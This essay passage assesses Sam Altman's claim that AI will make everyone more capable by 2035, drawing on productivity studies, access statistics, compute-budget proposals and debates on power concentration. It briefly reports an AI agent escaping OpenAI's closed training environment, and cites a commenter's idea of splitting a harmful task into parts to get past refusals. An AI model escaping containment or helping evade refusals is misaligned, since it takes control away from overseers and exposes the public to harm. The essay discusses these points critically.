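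Church published the key and a program that reproduces the solution. He says Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a well-known list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution and marked the letter as solved, according to DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026). This is a real accomplishment by someone outside the AI companies, though Church, a security engineer, probably knows better than most people how to attack a cipher.

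It also didn't stay rare for long. AFP reported in October that, according to Tomokiyo, AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Hardly anyone will notice now when someone solves an old cipher, even though such ciphers defeated experts for centuries.

Both cases suit AI unusually well. Other people could check the answers, and neither man needed a factory or a regulator's permission.

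### Who gains most from AI help

Individual successes can't show what happens to people in general, because few people write about those who got nowhere. Controlled studies are better evidence, but their results conflict on whether AI narrows the gaps between people.

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices gained around 30 percent, while the most experienced agents gained very little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it was partly passing on the habits of the best workers.

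In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues report a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half received an AI mentor on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, and the other half received a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well gained 15 to 20 percent, depending on the version of the paper, and those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up 8 to 10 percent worse off.

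The results probably differ because of the kind of work involved. A support agent gets a question with a known good answer, while a shopkeeper has to decide which problem to tackle and which advice to follow. Later analysis of the Kenyan result supports this, since the two groups got similar advice but chose and applied it differently. Becoming more impactful than anyone alive in 2025 is a lot more like running a business than answering support tickets, so the Kenyan result is more relevant. It is also worse for the claim than a widening gap alone would be, because the claim requires *everyone* to gain, and some of the shopkeepers did worse.

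Both studies used models that were primitive by the standards of 2026. METR's experiments with software developers show how quickly such results can become outdated. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Their mistake is a good reason to be wary of self-reports like those Altman mentions, from scientists who say AI has made them two or three times more productive.

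METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. The margin of error for each estimate included the possibility of no effect. METR warned that the estimates probably understated the time saved, because many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI, and those tasks dropped out of the comparison.

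Newer agents can both suggest a plan and carry it out, which might help the weaker Kenyan entrepreneurs with execution but not with choosing a plan. Altman expected experts to remain better than novices, as long as they embraced the new tools.

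## Who would hold the power

Altman doesn't assume that AI will make people more equal. In *Three Observations* he writes that technology usually improves health and prosperity on average and over the long term, but that "increasing equality does not seem technologically determined". He worries most about the balance of power between capital and labour, which "could easily get messed up" and may need early intervention. A company's owner can profit by replacing workers with AI, and those workers may lose their wages.

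The distribution of power is a problem for Altman's claim even if AI makes everyone far more capable. People who can do a great deal still have little power if others can do much more, or if nobody depends on them.

### The compute budget

Altman's two remedies are the compute budget and AI cheap enough that nobody needs one. He had described the budget in more detail on the All-In podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power, which they could use, resell or donate to something like cancer research. Tangermann called the idea vague in *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits* when the essay came out, and Altman still hasn't settled how large the share would be or who would pay for it.

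If people could sell their share, those with no use for AI would at least get some money, but the poorest would probably sell first and the use of AI would end up concentrated again. If they couldn't sell, a farmer without an internet connection would get nothing.

Cheaper AI saves people money, but it can also reduce what they earn from their work. If a company can buy an hour of bookkeeping from an AI for ten cents, a human bookkeeper will struggle to charge much more for the same work. The compute budget therefore addresses Altman's worry about capital and labour better than cheaper AI does, because it gives people a share of the capital.

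A generous compute budget for everyone would have to wait until prices fall from their 2026 levels, though. Uber limits its employees to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to the Miami Herald's *Sam Altman makes stunning admission about AI*. Giving everyone on earth that much would cost about $150 trillion a year, more than the whole world economy produces.

### Surveillance as the alternative

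Altman's case for individual empowerment rests partly on the alternative he fears, mass surveillance by authoritarian governments.

The danger is real, and falling prices make it worse, because the cheap AI that is supposed to empower individuals also makes it cheaper to watch them. If a government had a model read 10,000 words of each citizen's messages and recorded speech per day, it would cost about 73 cents per person per year at GPT-4o mini's 2024 input price of 15 cents per million tokens. For a country of 1.4 billion people, that is roughly $1 billion a year. A government could even use the same system to empower people and watch them, by giving everyone a personal AI and reading the conversations.

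The Decoder contrasted Altman's essay with one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and thought people would have to fight for that outcome. Altman doesn't explain why empowering individuals would stop an authoritarian government from building its own surveillance system, though his argument needs an explanation.

Other paths are also likely. Democratic governments could restrict the most dangerous uses of AI and leave the rest alone, much as they regulate medicines. A few companies could also end up with most of the power. Altman (2026) raised this possibility fourteen months later in *Our principles*, where he wrote that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way.

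That pair of options is also incomplete. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions* pointed out that the pair leaves out a market with many competing providers. If decentralisation means only that everyone has access to AI, OpenAI can supply most of it and still call the result decentralised.

Mowshowitz read the surveillance passage as a warning that any safety precautions would let the authoritarians win. That reading is too harsh, because Altman allows for "major decisions and limitations related to AGI safety" that people won't like. But Altman names only one alternative, a frightening one, which makes caution look more dangerous than it is.

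### Some AI and the best AI

The Decoder also objected that inequalities of power and knowledge can persist even when nearly everyone has access to enormous intellectual capacity. A commenter in *Altman blog on post AGI world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that even if you have a cheap and friendly AI, somebody else's much more powerful AI might take your property by entirely legal means if it wants what you own. The commenter added that even in 2025, the strongest AIs weren't open to the public.

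This objection is hard to answer wherever people compete. A tenant with an AI lawyer is better off than one with no lawyer, but may be no better off than before if the landlord has a stronger AI lawyer. The objection is much weaker for a tenant who wants to learn chemistry or write a film.

Altman's best counterexample is the transistor, whose benefits reached almost everyone through cheap goods. But policy helped spread those benefits. AT&T, whose researchers invented the transistor in 1947, settled a US antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly for free. People also own the transistors in their phones, whereas they usually rent AI from a company that can raise the price, change the model or close the account.

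Boaz Barak, who reviewed drafts of Altman's essay, worries in *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, that concentrated power could be the "default path". Computers spread to ordinary people in the 1970s because they became small and cheap, but the best AI systems are getting bigger, as scaling laws would suggest, and run in ever larger data centres. Barak doesn't think concentrated power is inevitable, since voters and legislators can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual autonomy.

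Competition weakens the objection somewhat. According to the Miami Herald, Altman disclosed that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in corporate spending on AI, so no single company can dictate terms. However, competition between a few large companies mainly protects customers from high prices, and it doesn't stop those companies from keeping their strongest models for themselves.

Open-weight models do more, because nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. Sources disagree about how close these models are to the frontier. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI...*, wrote that Chinese open-weight models had matched the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, assumed that closed American models had a large lead. The best open-weight models are probably some months behind, which is a long time in AI. If the length of task that models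 can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long.

The case of Claude Mythos Preview can support either side. In April 2026 Anthropic gave this model, one of the most capable in the world, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, because it was so good at hacking. Only about two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. I think most readers would agree that Anthropic was right to be careful, and anyone who does has to accept that equal access to the best AI can conflict with safety.

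### Who had access in 2026

More than a billion people use AI. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* refers in passing to OpenAI having a billion users, which would be about one person in eight.

Many others can't use it at all. According to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026), 6.3 billion people are online, or 76 percent of the world's population, and 2 billion are not. The share online was 74 percent a year earlier. If it keeps rising by two percentage points a year, it will reach 94 percent in 2035, the date in Altman's claim, and more than 500 million people will still be offline.

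The gap between countries is much wider. Wang (2026), in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*, reports from the same data that 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. Weak coverage can't explain most of this, because 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G signal. Many people lack a device. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged ten or over own a mobile phone, and cheaper tokens won't help those without one.

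Usage is even more unequal than access. In June 2026 Altman said that OpenAI's heaviest internal user went through about 100 billion tokens a month and that someone outside the company used even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). The global average was 100,000 tokens per person, or about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. OpenAI's heaviest internal user went through about a million times as many tokens as the average person.

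Tokens are a crude measure of power, and some heavy users waste them. Amazon scrapped an internal ranking of AI use after a senior executive told staff to stop using AI for its own sake. Still, a gap of a million is so large that even a lot of waste would hardly matter.

The history of these numbers is more encouraging. In 2019, OpenAI's heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month, which may have been the world record. In 2026, the average person used that many. This is the kind of change Altman describes, though in token use rather than accomplishment.

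If the supply of chips grows 2.5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, the world could produce a million times as many tokens of the same quality in about seven years. By 2033 there would be enough for everyone to use 100 billion tokens a month. But Altman expects another million-fold rise in usage, and if the heaviest users' consumption grows that much too, they will be as far ahead of everyone else as they were in 2026.

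### When nobody needs your work

Workers have power partly because employers need them. A strike works only if the employer loses something when people stop working.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI to oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, because their income doesn't depend on a healthy and educated population. Drago and Laine argue that if AI can replace most workers, governments and companies everywhere will have a similar reason to stop investing in people.

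Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. AI could take over these roles one at a time. Each replacement might look sensible to whoever made it, but people would slowly lose their influence, without any coup or rogue machine.

Both arguments apply even if Altman's claim comes true. Someone in 2035 might be able to design a better engine than any engineer of 2025 could and still have no bargaining power, because the car company's own AI could design one too.

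Norway is the obvious counterexample to Drago and Laine's argument. It had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. Good institutions can survive a source of wealth that doesn't depend on workers if they are in place first, which supports Altman's remark about early intervention.

A different reply is that people will always value one another. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humans are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care very much about machines. Barak similarly argues that an economy is ultimately about what humans value. This is a good reason to expect nurses, athletes and musicians to still have paid work, but a weaker reason to expect a government to listen to them.

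OpenAI has also said it wants AI to complement people rather than replace them. Mowshowitz objected that no company can simply choose this, because its competitors will build the replacements and make more money. Altman and Pachocki seem torn. In a June 2026 plan, they wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but the plan's first goal for OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher. They expect AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

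### If everyone had a powerful AI

The arguments so far depend on wider access to AI being good. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks that giving everyone a "superassistant" would be extremely dangerous, because it is easier to attack people than to defend them. One person could use it to design a virus. OpenAI could train its assistant to refuse, but a determined user could split the job into harmless-looking parts, or use the assistant to help build one that doesn't refuse.

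Other commenters looked for ways to make Altman's vision work. One suggested that a single well-behaved superintelligence, or a coalition of them, could serve everyone equally and refuse to make weapons. Another proposed dividing the planet into zones that allow different levels of AI, with a superintelligence keeping all of them safe. These ideas might work, but each puts an enforcer above everyone else, and whoever controlled the enforcer would hold the real power.

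Attackers may not have such a large advantage in every field. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted hacking had risen markedly, but said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Biology is more worrying because the human body can't be patched like software. Altman wrote in *Our principles* that no AI company could protect the world from new pathogens on its own.

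Altman's February 2025 essay doesn't mention that people could lose control of AI altogether. Mowshowitz was appalled that Altman didn't raise the possibility even to dismiss it. He also asked how people could stay in charge when those who made their own decisions would be at a disadvantage against those who left everything to their "unlimited genius" AI. If the AI makes every important choice, it is debatable whether its owner has accomplished anything.

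### Altman's later position

Altman began to fill this gap within four months. *The Gentle Singularity* proposed an order of steps, which the February essay had lacked. The first was to solve the alignment problem, which he defined as robustly guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want in the long term. Only then would he make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

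He also became more willing to give up some empowerment. In *Our principles* he wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Two months later, he and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could help slow frontier AI development when necessary.

Altman was still worried about liberty in an August 2026 interview. Wheatley reports that Altman feared a handful of companies or people would control AI, and that people frightened of losing control to AI would help bring this about by trading too much liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. The argument is much the same as in the 2025 essay, except that the threat now comes from within the AI industry.

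By September, Altman was treating both dangers as equally unacceptable. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him on a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI itself nor a small group of people gains too much control. A couple of days later, he called public fears about AI power justified and said that a company's commitment to safety shouldn't depend on what its rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*).

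That same month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and used this to argue for shared rules, so that careful companies don't fall behind.

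Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the case for such rules on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They give human empowerment as their reason both for building AI and for limiting how far superintelligence exceeds people. An AI adds to someone's power only while that person can direct it and notice when it goes wrong, so an AI far beyond human understanding might leave its owner with less power than a weaker one would.

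Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a series of limits and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow", in the words of an Altman post quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, at Anthropic, replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

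Altman used to think that empowering people required accepting more risk, but he now thinks it requires accepting limits. He still wants everyone to have powerful AI, and OpenAI still builds some of the most capable models. Landymore found it absurd that the head of such a company would complain about the speed of progress.

Altman and Brockman also leave the hardest parts of the proposal open: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that didn't. Even if everyone obeyed the limit, it would restrict how capable AI is, not who owns it. A company could stay below the limit and run a million copies of a model while most of its customers could afford only one.
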